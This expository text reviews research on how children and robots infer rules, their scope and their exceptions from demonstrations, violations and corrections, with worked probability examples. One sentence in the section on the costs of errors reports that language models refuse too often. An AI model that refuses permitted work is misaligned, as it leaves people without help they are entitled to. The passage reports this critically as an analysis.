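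Protest rates measure children's beliefs only indirectly, though. A child might protest when she thinks a norm is only fairly likely, because little happens to her if she is wrong. Butler and colleagues similarly note that an early mistake does little harm as long as the child drops it when she sees evidence against it. Frequent protest could therefore come from a strong prior, a low threshold for speaking up, or both. Asking children how sure they are, or having them bet stickers on what the next adult will do, might help separate the two, although a bet would measure what they expect rather than what they think is right.

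It is also unclear where a strong prior would come from. Some researchers believe that humans inherit a psychological mechanism for learning norms, and they cite protests by three-year-olds as part of the evidence. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Cecilia Heyes argues that children instead develop their understanding of norms through social interaction, using general-purpose abilities. A three-year-old has had time to learn such a prior, because she has seen adults use spoons, toothbrushes and door handles thousands of times, mostly in the same ways.

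### Compared with a constraint learner

A constraint learner infers constraints from the reward a demonstrator gave up. If a courier goes around a park when cutting through it would have saved her a kilometer, her route suggests a ban on entering the park. An adult who chooses one of ten equally easy methods gives up nothing, so the learner has no such evidence.

With Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, banning any one of the nine unused methods after one demonstration would reduce the KL divergence by ln(10/9), or 0.105. At their usual threshold of 0.1, the algorithm would accept this ban and then the other eight, leaving only the method it had seen. If there were eleven methods instead of ten, the first ban would reduce the divergence by only 0.095, and the algorithm would accept no bans. Whether it forbids every unused method or none would therefore depend on whether someone had listed ten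 ways to move a block or eleven.

An engineer would struggle even to write down a nominal reward for pushing the snail shell forward with a piece of wood. The action achieves nothing that anyone could want, so the adult had no better alternative to pass up. The child's method still works here because it doesn't require her to know what the adult was trying to achieve. It also lets her learn arbitrary conventions that people give up nothing by following, such as which hand to shake with.

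The adult in the 2011 experiment performed the same action in all four versions. A constraint learner given only the states and actions would have had to draw the same conclusion every time, but the children also used his hesitation as evidence. Engineers could record a demonstrator's manner too, but the usual formalism does not represent it because it assumes that the demonstrator is competent and knows the rules.

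When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer saw an agent pass up a neighbor's apple, the odds it gave to a norm against taking it rose about eightfold. The newcomer started by giving each norm a probability of 5 percent and accepted a norm at 95 percent, so one such observation was not enough. It would have been enough if the newcomer had started at about 70 percent, but it would then have accepted norms much faster, including many of the wrong ones among its 68 candidates.

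### From the right way to the forbidden ones

In these experiments, children see a right way to act and have to infer that other ways are wrong. Written as a constraint, "push the block with the suction head" forbids getting the block into the gutter by any other method but allows leaving the block alone.

A child who sees one method demonstrated and concludes that others are prohibited has to assume that the activity has only one correct form. One method being right doesn't make the others wrong. For example, a restaurant may accept both cash and cards, and a customer who sees someone pay in cash would be mistaken to object when someone else uses a card.

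A child who infers a norm from a single action has to decide which features of the action belong to the rule. In the board task, Max didn't use the suction head, and in another task he pushed a small wheel with his nose instead of a rubber brick. A child who objected might have thought that he had to use the tool, or that he had to follow every step in the same way. Only the first rule would let him push the block along a different path. Since Max tried only one alternative per task, we can't tell from the children's objections how much they thought was forbidden.

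Children tend to copy steps that plainly have no effect, which is called overimitation. Schmidt and Rakoczy report that children treat such steps as a required part of a conventional activity and protest when someone reaches the goal without them. But children leave out the same steps when the aim is to get something done efficiently. So what they infer is forbidden after watching a demonstration depends on what they think the activity is.

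Children can also learn that a second method is acceptable, as the three-year-olds did in the control version of the first daxing experiment.

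## Rules drawn too wide or too narrow

A child who sees an adult push a block with a suction head may be right that there is a rule but misjudge what it covers. Overgeneralization means extending a rule to acts, people or situations that it doesn't cover. The opposite error is leaving out some that it does cover. In the cafeteria where diners must return their trays, a visitor could make either error about the acts, the people or the situations.

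| | Too wide | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Which acts the rule covers | She takes the salt shaker to the rack as well | She returns the tray but leaves her dirty glass on the table |
| Whom it binds | She scolds a cleaner who puts a tray down to wipe a table | She thinks only employees have to return trays |
| Where it holds | She carries her plate to the kitchen of a restaurant with waiters | She returns her tray at lunch but not at breakfast |

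Evidence about one situation may reveal little about others. Seeing a hundred employees return their trays at lunch doesn't show whether visitors must return theirs at breakfast.

### "Goed" and "breaked"

The best-measured case of a rule that covers too much comes from grammar. Most English verbs form the past tense with -ed, but about 180 don't. Children who have picked up the pattern sometimes apply it to those verbs and say "goed" or "breaked", an error linguists call overregularization. They can't be copying adults, who almost never say such things.

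Overregularization errors such as "breaked" are less common than their fame suggests. *Overregularization in language acquisition*, which Gary Marcus and five colleagues published in 1992, analyzed 11,521 past-tense uses of irregular verbs by 83 children. The median child made the error in 2.5 percent of them. *Why do children say "breaked"?* (Marcus, 1996) gives average rates of 4.2 percent for preschoolers, 2.5 percent for first graders and 1 percent for fourth graders. Adults make the error about once in 25,000 opportunities.

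Marcus explains these figures with a rule that adds -ed to any verb and a memory that holds irregular forms such as "went". Whenever a speaker retrieves an irregular form, it blocks the rule. A young child has heard "went" less often than an adult, so retrieval fails more often, and the rule then produces "goed". On this account, children should make fewer errors with verbs they hear more, and 18 of the 19 children whom Marcus and his colleagues could test showed that pattern. Children also shouldn't overregularize before they have learned the rule. In early recordings, a boy called Adam added -ed to only 8 percent of the regular verbs that needed it, and he used irregular verbs correctly or left them unmarked. His errors began in the period when that figure reached 73 percent.

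Blocking also explains how children could recover from errors like "goed" without reliable correction. A child who assumes that each verb has one past tense needs only to hear "went" often enough to remember it. The assumption lets the child rule out "goed" from correct examples alone, though it is occasionally wrong, since "dreamed" and "dreamt" are both English.

*More overregularizations after all* (2000) disputes the claim that children have little to unlearn. It reports substantial periods of overregularization in three children, including Adam, and argues that overall rates would be low for most children even if they regarded the wrong forms as genuine alternatives. An average can hide such a period. Suppose a child uses common verbs correctly 950 times, says "broke" 25 times and says "breaked" 25 times. Her overall error rate is 2.5 percent, but she gets the past tense of "break" wrong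 half the time.

Blocking doesn't help when no single correct form competes with the wrong one. A child who says "I said her no" will hear adults say "I said no to her", but that doesn't rule out her version, because "gave it to her" and "gave her it" are both acceptable. Hsu and Chater (2010) use an account in which the learner looks for the shortest total description of the grammar and the sentences heard. Stating an extra restriction lengthens the grammar but shortens the description of each sentence, because fewer sentences are possible. If a restriction takes 20 bits to state and saves 0.1 bits on each relevant sentence, the savings equal the added length after 200 such sentences. Hsu and Chater use this to estimate how much language a child must hear to learn a given restriction. Restrictions on rare verbs should take longest to learn.

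Norms are often more like "gave her it" than like "went", because one accepted way of doing something doesn't block another.

### Copying useless steps

Overimitation, the copying of useless steps, can also make a rule too wide, because the child treats every step of a demonstration as necessary.

In 2007, the psychologists Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil tried to train children not to copy useless steps. An adult took a toy out of a familiar container, such as a clear jar, using a necessary step (unscrewing the lid) and a silly one (tapping the jar with a feather). The experimenter praised the children, who were between three and five, for picking out the silly step. The children then watched an adult open an unfamiliar puzzle box using both useful and useless steps. They copied the useless ones even when the experimenter had told them to leave out anything silly. Lyons and his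 colleagues concluded that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions to be part of how an object works, and so form a mistaken belief about causes.

Ben Kenward, Markus Karlsson and Joanna Persson argued in 2011 that norms explain the copying better. When they asked five-year-olds what one had to do to get the reward, most didn't mention the useless step, though most did mention an equivalent step that was necessary. The children were also unsure what the useless step was for. Kenward and his colleagues proposed that children either don't know the step's purpose or think people are supposed to do it. The researchers acknowledged that when a box hides its mechanism, anyone might reasonably infer that every step matters.

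The protests that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe support the norm account, at least for games and other conventional activities. A child who objects when a puppet skips a step and still reaches the goal has just seen that the step isn't needed. If she had believed only that the step was needed to reach the goal, the puppet's success should have surprised her, but it would have given her no reason to call the puppet wrong.

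The two explanations imply different remedies. Showing a child the inside of the box could correct a false belief about causes, but it wouldn't tell her whether the step is part of the game. If it is, she isn't overgeneralizing. Most constraint learners can't confuse causes with rules in this way, because the engineer gives them the dynamics and they infer only the constraint.

### Doing and allowing

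A learner may also misjudge what kind of rule applies. "Don't drop litter" forbids only the act of dropping it, while "Don't let litter lie here" also forbids walking past litter that somebody else dropped. In *Rational rules*, Nichols calls a rule act-based if it prohibits people from producing an outcome but not from allowing it.

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) argues that people can use sound statistical inference to conclude that a rule forbids causing an outcome but not failing to prevent it. Participants saw examples of someone breaking a rule and then answered questions about new cases. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, when every example showed a person causing an outcome, participants applied the rule to similar acts but not to failures to prevent the outcome. They extended the rule to such failures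 only when the examples included some.

The argument rests on the size principle, which favors the smallest set that fits the examples, in this case violations. Everything that breaks "Don't drop litter" also breaks "Don't let litter lie", but a person can also break the second rule by failing to pick litter up. Suppose half of all violations of the wider rule are such omissions. Each example of a person dropping litter then favors the narrower rule by 2 to 1, and four examples favor it by 16 to 1.

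A single example gives only 2 to 1 under that assumption, yet Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that one was enough for participants in the 2016 study. Participants must have thought omissions were a much larger share of the violations, or have expected an act-based rule from the start. Ayars and Nichols favor the second explanation, arguing that people expect new rules to be act-based because most rules they have learned are. To test this, they taught some participants three rules that prohibited allowing an outcome, and others three rules that prohibited only producing one. The first group was more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing its outcome. Three such rules had more effect than one. The experiments show that experience can shift the expectation, but not that it created it.

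The size principle also assumes that the examples are a fair sample of violations. A parent usually notices when a child drops a wrapper but rarely notices when the child walks past one. Most reprimands would then be for dropping litter, even if the household rule also forbade leaving it there, and a child who reasoned as Nichols and colleagues describe would infer too narrow a rule.

People do learn wide rules. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays, and asks that a theory of moral learning explain these too. The post *Learning social rules* suggests one explanation. It accepts narrow readings of arbitrary rules and even of laws, but argues that people should ask what purpose a moral rule serves. If the purpose of a litter rule is a clean park, leaving litter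 on the ground defeats that purpose just as dropping it does. A learner who infers the purpose can therefore extend the rule to omissions without seeing anyone reprimanded for one, though she may infer it wrongly.

### Whom a rule binds

Many rules apply only to some people. For example, cashiers may take money from the register, but customers may not. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether people use statistical evidence to work out whom a rule applies to.

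Researchers told 480 adults about an island with roughly 100 inhabitants. In most versions, the inhabitants belonged to two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and about 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video in which four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, were each labeled "This is against the rule." They then judged whether other islanders were breaking the rule, including a ribbon wearer from the other group. The researchers varied what share of the population belonged to the group in the video.

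If the rule binds everyone, it would be a much stranger coincidence for all four violators to come from one group when that group makes up 20 percent of the island than when it makes up 80 percent. For a group with share s, the size principle favors a rule for that group alone by (1/s)^4, which is 625 to 1 at 20 percent and about 2.4 to 1 at 80 percent. Partington and colleagues compared people's answers with those of a model that starts with even odds and then applies this formula. They also tested 120 children aged five to eight in two of the versions. The table shows how often each applied the rule outside the group in the video.

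| Group's share of the island | Model | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | Not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | Not tested |

Adults and older children adjusted the rule's scope in the direction the evidence suggested. Among children aged seven and eight, 24 percent of usable answers applied the rule to everyone, even a visitor to the island, when the violators came from the small group, compared with 55 percent when they came from the large one. Among those aged five and six, the figures were 62 and 58 percent, so the younger children mostly applied the rule to everyone regardless of the evidence. But even they showed some sensitivity to group size when asked to put the rule into words.

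Both adults and children applied the rule more widely than the model did. Partington and colleagues call this a bias toward inclusive rules. They contrast it with the common view that people tend from early childhood to tie norms to groups. Earlier experiments with Hibbles and Glerks, which had seemed to support that view, described what each group usually did instead of pointing out violations.

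A simple bias doesn't explain the adults' figures very well. Adults would have had to start out favoring an inclusive rule by about 240 to 1 to produce the 28 percent in the first row, but by only about 2 to 1 to produce the 48 percent in the third. They may instead have given the examples less weight than the model did. If they started out undecided and counted the four violations as about 0.6 of one independent example, the formula gives 28, 40 and 47 percent for the first three rows, close to what they answered. Doing so would be sensible, since somebody had evidently chosen which islanders to point out.

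This can't explain the youngest children's responses. When the violators came from the small group, these children applied the rule to the other group 66 percent of the time, while an undecided learner who ignored the evidence completely would do so only 50 percent of the time. The children seem to expect rules to bind everyone, which fits the finding that three-year-olds readily enforce a norm on a puppet after watching one adult.

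A rule can also come to apply to more people without the learner seeing any new violations. May mentions the rapid change in American attitudes toward gay people, which he attributes largely to people noticing that they loved a gay relative or friend while rejecting other gay people. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum model a similar process in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (2017). When the learner in their model comes to value one outsider more than its general principles would predict, it adjusts those principles, which can raise the value it places on everyone in that person's group.

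Disagreement about a rule can help a learner work out where it applies. May cites Nichols's example of an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month and then hears people in films call it a summer month. She can reconcile the two by concluding that the answer depends on the hemisphere. Similarly, a child who hears some people condemn marriage between cousins and others accept it may conclude that the rule depends on the community. Demonstrations can also provide this clue if the learner sees people elsewhere freely doing what nobody does at home.

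### From violations to permitted acts

The participants in these experiments on rules saw labeled violations, whereas a learner with one-sided evidence sees only permitted acts. The size principle favors the smallest set that contains the examples, so it leads to a narrow prohibition when the examples are violations and a broad one when they are permitted acts.

On the island where Hibbles make up 20 percent of the population, the video showed four Hibbles wearing ribbons and labeled them all as breaking the rule. This favors a ban for Hibbles alone by 625 to 1, which would leave Glerks free to wear ribbons. If the video had labeled the same four Hibbles as allowed to wear ribbons, the odds would favor a permission for Hibbles alone by the same ratio, and Glerks would not be allowed to wear them. People's caution about extending a prohibition in these studies is therefore no reason to expect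 caution when they learn from demonstrations.

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found a similar reversal when they asked about acts that no rule mentioned. Participants who had learned prohibitions assumed that these acts were allowed, while those who had learned permissions assumed that they were forbidden. Participants who had learned one rule of each kind still tended to assume that unmentioned acts were allowed, but were less likely to do so if the act could cause harm.

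A set of demonstrations only partly resembles a list of permissions, but the resemblance might lead people to treat it as one and forbid whatever it leaves out. Someone who states a permission usually implies that the act would otherwise be in doubt, whereas a courier who rides down a street implies nothing about other streets.

### What each error costs

A needless prohibition wastes opportunities, while a missing one allows harm. Suppose a delivery robot isn't sure whether it may cross a lawn. If crossing is allowed, going around costs a little time, a. If crossing is forbidden, doing it causes damage, b. When p is the probability that crossing is forbidden, the robot should go around if

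p × b > (1 − p) × a

which means that p must be greater than a/(a + b). If the damage is 99 times as bad as the detour, the robot should stay off the lawn whenever it thinks there is more than a 1 percent chance of a ban. A learner that follows this policy will forbid many things that are allowed, and it will be right to do so.

That calculation covers a single trip. Over many trips, it also matters which mistake gets discovered. If the robot crosses a forbidden lawn, the owner sees the tracks and complains, so the mistake may happen only once. But nothing reveals a needless detour, so the robot repeats it every day. Over 250 trips, the loss from a needless prohibition is 250a, and the threshold rises from 1 percent to about 72 percent. This assumes that the first crossing reveals the ban and does only damage the owner can tolerate. If the damage goes unnoticed, the robot will repeat it too,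 and the threshold returns to 1 percent. If the first crossing could kill someone, the robot can't rely on learning from it.

An observer who sees only good behavior can discover that her rule is too strict, because someone may do what it forbids, but she can't discover that it is too loose. Once she stops watching and acts on her own belief, an overly strict rule keeps her away from the evidence against it. A child who protests when other people break such a rule may be told she is wrong, but a robot that quietly takes a detour to obey it gets no such correction.

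Standard tests of constraint learning have a similar weakness, since a constraint that forbids too much can still produce a very low violation rate, as it did for Peng and Billard's robot arm. False positives like those in Scobee and Sastry's grid experiment show up only if researchers compare the learned constraint with the real one or measure how much reward the robot loses. Language models make the corresponding error when they refuse too often, though users can at least see the refusals.

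### Choosing how strict to be

If the two errors have different costs, the person who bears them should be able to say how much risk of each is acceptable. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the user set a confidence level, such as 90 percent. Their program then looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. The user thereby accepts a 10 percent risk that the constraint is too weak. For a car that must keep its distance, this means choosing a gap that has a 90 percent chance of being at least as long as the shortest safe gap. (The paper's own version of this example has the comparison the wrong way around.)

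Earlier methods that considered many possible constraints returned their average. This average isn't guaranteed to be strict enough, and it doesn't become stricter when there are few demonstrations.

The program gives each trajectory a score between 0 and 1. In the paper's example of a car changing lanes, the score is the proportion of people who would call the maneuver safe. This proportion is unknown, so the program represents it with a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. Two numbers determine the distribution's shape, one for the evidence that the trajectory is acceptable and one for the evidence that it isn't. A neural network produces both by comparing the trajectory with every demonstration. The program then takes a deliberately low estimate. At 90 percent confidence, it uses the value that the true proportion has a 90 percent chance of exceeding.

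In a simple case, n demonstrations closely match the new maneuver and no evidence counts against it. If every proportion was considered equally likely at the start, the score at confidence level λ is (1 − λ)^(1/(n + 1)).

| Matching demonstrations | Score at 50% confidence | Score at 70% confidence | Score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
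| 10 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The program trains a policy to avoid trajectories with low scores. A user who demands high confidence but has few demonstrations therefore gets a very strict constraint and a policy that earns little reward. More demonstrations raise the scores and loosen the constraint. If the policy earns less than the user needs, there are too few demonstrations for that level of confidence, and the user can either collect more or accept less confidence.

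Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and on two driving tasks based on recordings of German highways. With the confidence level at 70 percent, the share of trips with a violation fell below 30 percent for every robot except a pendulum that was difficult for all the methods. For a walking robot with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level in steps from 30 to 90 percent reduced both violations and reward. With the level held at 80 percent, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 300 raised the robot's reward, and it still violated the constraint on fewer than 20 percent of trips.

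They treat these violation rates as a sign that the confidence levels are accurate, but the two quantities are different. Suppose the learned constraint is slightly too weak in every run, and the robot breaks the true one on 20 percent of its trips. That rate would look fine for a confidence level of 70 percent, although the learned constraint was never strict enough. To check the confidence level directly, one would compare the learned constraint with the true one in each run and count how often the learned constraint was at least as strict.

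The method also assumes that the demonstrators never make mistakes, that the learner knows their reward, and that there is a simulator to train in. Later work relaxes some of these requirements. Zhang and colleagues generate counterfactual trajectories inside a model learned from the demonstrations, and Shah and colleagues infer the demonstrators' goals along with the constraint. Neither method lets the user set a confidence level.

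Qadri and colleagues' result about unavoidable crashes complicates the "at least as strict" test. A constraint that covers every state from which a truck can't avoid hitting a tree would certainly pass, but it would be needlessly strict for a bicycle. Raising the confidence level would only make it stricter.

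## What a correction adds

In the foreign cafeteria, the visitor could tell a rule from a habit only after an onlooker scolded a diner for leaving a tray behind. The scolding is corrective feedback, which is any response that marks an act as wrong, such as a protest, a reprimand, a stop signal or a corrected version of the act. It gives the learner an example of a forbidden act, as a refused sale did for the observer of the sugar shop.

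### A violation and what follows it

On its own, a violation is evidence against a rule. Suppose the visitor starts with a probability of 0.5 that diners must return their trays. If there is a rule, 20 percent of diners leave their trays behind, and if there isn't, 60 percent do. After seeing one abandoned tray, the visitor should lower the probability to

(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

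Suppose also that an onlooker objects to half of abandoned trays if there is a rule, but to only 5 percent if there isn't, because a few people like clean tables. An objection is then ten times as likely with a rule as without one, and it raises the probability of a rule from 0.25 to about 0.77. If the onlooker says nothing, the probability falls to about 0.15.

With the same numbers, each returned tray doubles the odds of a rule, so two returned trays bring the probability to 0.8. This is slightly higher than the probability after the violation and the objection together, so the objection isn't unusually strong evidence. Unlike a returned tray, though, it can separate a rule from a habit. In the last column of the table, the alternative to a rule is a habit that people also break 20 percent of the time, and onlookers again object to 5 percent of abandoned trays.

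| What the visitor sees | Probability of a rule, if the alternative is that people do as they like | Probability of a rule, if the alternative is a habit |
|---|---|---|
| One returned tray | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Ten returned trays | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| One abandoned tray | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| An abandoned tray and an objection | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| An abandoned tray and silence | 0.15 | 0.34 |

In the middle column, returned trays are strong evidence of a rule only because the example assumes that people without one would usually leave their trays. When the alternative is a habit of returning trays, the diners' behavior can't distinguish it from a rule, so the visitor learns only from the onlooker.

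Tan and Ong tested whether people draw such inferences, using two illustrated stories and 200 American adults recruited online. In one story, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray on the table, and Casey sees it. In the other, Avery drops a crumpled piece of paper on a city street, and Darcy sees it. For each story, about 50 participants rated how likely it was that a norm existed before anyone acted, and about 50 others rated it after imagining what the characters might do.

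In both stories, belief in the norm was lower after the violation and rose again when the onlooker asked the offender to put things right. But many participants were sure of the norm from the start, which made a fall easy to detect and a rise after compliance hard to detect, so the experiment can't show how much people learn from compliance. Tan and Ong suggest repeating it in an unfamiliar setting where participants have no idea what the norms are.

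Participants also became more confident that Casey personally wanted the tray returned. An objection can reflect a personal preference, just as returning a tray can, though this is less likely if several people object or the objector has nothing to gain.

### Norms, desires and actions

Tan and Ong also wanted to know how people think norms influence behavior. They compared three causal models:

- In the joint-effect model, norms and desires influence actions separately. Bailey might return the tray out of duty, without wanting to.
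- In the desire-mediation model, a norm affects what people do only by changing what they want.
- In the fully connected model, a norm changes what people want and also influences their actions directly.

Tan and Ong set the probabilities in each model from some participants' ratings, then used the model to predict eight judgments that other participants made about each story. The table shows the correlations between predictions and judgments.

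| Model | Tray story | Litter story | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.939 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 | 0.931 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 | 0.905 |

Participants' direct answers counted against two of these models. Participants thought that what people want depends on whether there is a norm, contrary to the joint-effect model. They also thought a norm would change what someone did even if that person's desires stayed the same, contrary to the desire-mediation model. Yet these two models best predicted the judgments about trays. Tan and Ong suggest that participants may have differed too much in how they thought about norms for the average ratings to identify one model.

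The models differed more clearly on the litter story. In the desire-mediation model, the littering was mainly due to Avery's wish to drop the paper, so the model predicted that people would keep believing in the norm more strongly than they did. The fully connected model made the best predictions, and Tan and Ong prefer it overall. But its lead in the average is only 0.008 and comes entirely from one of the two stories. The results are much better evidence that people learn from violations and objections than that they use any particular causal model.

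### Locating the fault

A learner who hears that something was wrong still has to work out what it was. Suppose a robot crosses a floor, passing through five cells it knows nothing about, and someone says afterward that its path broke a rule. There are 2^5 = 32 ways for those cells to be allowed or forbidden, and the complaint rules out only the one in which all five are allowed. If the person instead points to one forbidden cell, the complaint rules out the 16 combinations in which that cell is allowed.

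Chou and colleagues made their artificial violations more informative by varying only short segments of a safe path. Similarly, if a robot departs from a known safe path at a single point, it can learn as much from "That was wrong" as from someone pointing to the exact mistake.

The timing of a correction can be even more informative. Suppose the person watches the robot and stops it as it enters the third unknown cell. If she would have stopped it at the first forbidden cell, the first two must be allowed and the third forbidden, which leaves 4 of the 32 combinations. If she might have reacted one cell late, either the second or the third could be the first forbidden cell, and 12 combinations remain.

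A learner can know which act was wrong without knowing why. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot learns that it shouldn't pick up the mug because it belongs to Casey. If the speaker had said only "Don't," the robot couldn't have told whether the problem was the owner, the color or the coffee still in the mug. In training, a language model may receive a single score for a whole answer, which identifies neither the faulty step nor the reason it was wrong.

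### The corrections children hear

Parents often show a child where an error is without mentioning that there is one. If a child says "He breaked it" and her father asks "He broke it?", the two sentences have the same meaning and differ in one word. *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence* argues that the child can tell from this combination that the adult is correcting her, and can find her error from the difference. The evidence comes from recordings of five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French.

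When parents rephrase a child's sentence, they are often checking what the child meant, so they may rephrase correct sentences too. If they rephrased 40 percent of ungrammatical sentences and 20 percent of grammatical ones, each rephrasing would only double the odds that the child had made an error. Marcus doubted that children could rely on parents' feedback because of this kind of noise. But a rephrasing also supplies the correct form, which, by Marcus's own account, is what a child needs to stop saying "breaked".

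A reformulation shows less clearly where the error is when it differs from the original sentence in more than one place. The child who kept saying "Nobody don't like me" needed to make two changes and made only one.

Parents correct conduct more openly, and how firmly they do so depends on what the child has done. Dahl compared how mothers responded when children harmed someone, did something dangerous, or caused mess or inconvenience. Few of the interventions he counted concerned harm.

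When children harmed someone, however, mothers were more likely to hold the child back or give a direct command, such as "Don't hit your brother," and less likely to distract the child, soften the message or give in.

Dahl had three reasons for expecting this. Mothers consider harm to others more important than mess. They also can't prevent it as easily, because a gate can keep a toddler off the stairs but can't stop her from biting the person holding her. Finally, harming others doesn't hurt the child who does it. Falling off a couch gives a toddler a reason to be careful next time, but she depends on other people's reactions to learn that biting her brother is wrong.

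A child could work out which rules are negotiable from how firmly her parents insist on each one. The children in Dahl's study complied most readily, and protested least, when their mothers stopped them from harming someone. They may already have seen rules against harm as different. Their behavior may also reflect their mothers' methods more than their understanding, since a child whose mother is holding her arm has little choice about complying.

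Dahl's categories don't include breaches of convention, such as eating soup with one's fingers where people use spoons. Researchers including Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana have studied how children think about such breaches. According to Schmidt and Rakoczy, interviews show that preschoolers distinguish breaches of convention from harmful acts. Dahl reports that by the age of three or four, children think the rule against harm applies everywhere and that people couldn't abolish it by agreement. Mothers' greater insistence might help children learn this distinction, but Dahl set out to describe the corrections, not to test what they teach.

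### Stop signals for a drone

Engineers can ask people for corrections instead of generating artificial violations. In the simplest case, a person watches a robot and stops it when it does something unsafe. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) use these signals to build a warning system for small drones. Their method doesn't require the drone's reward or demonstrations of the best way to fly. It does require examples of failure, which they collected in a simulator, where crashes do no damage.

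The program records the drone's state at each stop, along with states from flights that nobody stopped. In a new flight, it compares the current state's distance from the nearest stopped state with its distance from the nearest safe one. The lower the first distance is relative to the second, the more suspicious the state. The program has to decide how suspicious a state must be before it gives a warning, which it does by a statistical method called conformal prediction:

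1. It takes each stopped state in turn and scores it as if it were new, using only the other stopped states and the safe ones.
2. It sorts these scores from most to least suspicious.
3. If there are N stops and the user will accept missing a proportion ε of future failures, it sets the threshold at the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 25 stops and an acceptable miss rate of 20 percent, 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, which rounds up to 21, so the program uses the 21st score. A new failure is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 26, so the program should catch at least 80 percent of failures on average, however complicated the real constraint is. The lowest miss rate it can guarantee with 25 stops is 1 in 26, or 3.8 percent. The guarantee holds only if future failures come from the same source as the recorded ones.

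In one simulated test, a drone flew toward a goal among obstacles that its planner had no information about, and it crashed in 52 percent of flights. The program learned from 25 crashes. The simulator ended each flight automatically on collision, so no human judgment was involved. When the drone's plan entered the suspicious region, a backup controller steered it toward a route from an earlier safe flight. With this controller, the drone crashed in 14 percent of 50 flights.

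Simply constraining the planner to avoid the suspicious region worked less well, with crashes in 32 percent of flights. Its new routes tended to fail near the corners of the obstacles. The 25 crashes had shown where the original planner failed, but the altered planner sometimes failed elsewhere.

Feldman and colleagues also compared versions of the warning system that used different data. One version judged a state only by its distance from the safe flights, as a learner with one-sided evidence might. It gave many false alarms because the drone often started in a harmless place that no earlier flight had visited. The version that used both safe and stopped states gave the fewest false alarms. Even the version based on safe flights needed the recorded failures to set its threshold, so the comparison probably understates how much the failures contribute.

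People supplied the stop signals in two other tests. In one, a researcher watched 200 simulated flights toward a gate and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The program learned from camera images in 30 of the stopped flights and 100 of the safe ones, and on average it missed no more failures than the user had allowed. In the other, a researcher stopped 52 of 100 flights, for instance because the drone passed too close to a table or flew through a ladder. To cut the expected failure rate from 52 to 5 percent, Feldman and colleagues set the acceptable miss rate at 0.05/0.52, or about 9.6 percent.

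### Nudges in the right direction

A person can also correct a robot before it breaks a rule. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the user watches a robot move and tells it, for example, to go left. The robot immediately updates its constraint and carries on. The user makes most corrections while the robot is still in a region they consider safe, because a correction after a crash comes too late. If the robot leaves that region, the user can press an emergency stop.

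The robot uses only the direction of the correction and ignores its size. A person can more easily give the right direction ("left") than the right amount ("left by 12 degrees"). Earlier methods that learned from physical corrections, in which a person pushes the robot, generally used them to infer a reward and could be sensitive to how hard the person pushed.

The learner represents the constraint as a weighted sum of features that the engineer chose, and uses each correction to eliminate some of the possible weights. If every correction eliminates at least a tenth of the remaining possibilities, less than 1 percent will be left after 44. So if the weights that would satisfy the user make up more than 1 percent of the original possibilities, and no correction eliminates any of them, the user can't need more than 43 corrections. Xie and colleagues prove a limit of this general kind for their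 method.

This limit also lets the program detect that its hypothesis space is wrong. If no remaining weights can satisfy the user, the features can't express what the user wants, and the program reports this instead of continuing indefinitely. The learner on the nine-cell floor, which saw only safe walks, got no such warning about its list of rows and columns. In tests with two simulated games and a robot arm that poured water, users taught the constraint with tens of corrections.

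### A robot that learns about property

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati built a robot that learns which objects it may touch. It stores norms as rules, such as "Don't throw an object away if somebody owns it," along with permissions for individual objects. When somebody forbids an action on one object, the robot looks for a general rule that covers this case and as few permitted cases as possible. When somebody allows an action that a rule forbids, the robot narrows the rule.

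People can also give the robot a rule directly. If someone says "Don't touch my stuff," the robot may narrow the rule to fit what it has already learned, but it doesn't extend the rule to everyone's belongings. Tan and colleagues reason that speakers often leave out details that are clear from context, but rarely say something narrow when they mean something much broader.

They tested the program on 20 simulated blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and the other five had no owner. The hidden norms forbade the robot to throw away anything owned, to pick up one particular person's blocks, or to collect red blocks. The table shows how accurately the program's rules predicted what was forbidden after it learned the permissions for some of the blocks. A program that assumed everything was allowed would have been right 58 percent of the time.

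| Share of blocks with known permissions | Accuracy, owners known for certain | Accuracy, owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

The program could predict well without learning the right rules. When it had few examples or uncertain information about who owned what, the rules it learned often differed considerably from the real ones, because many rules fit a small set of cases.

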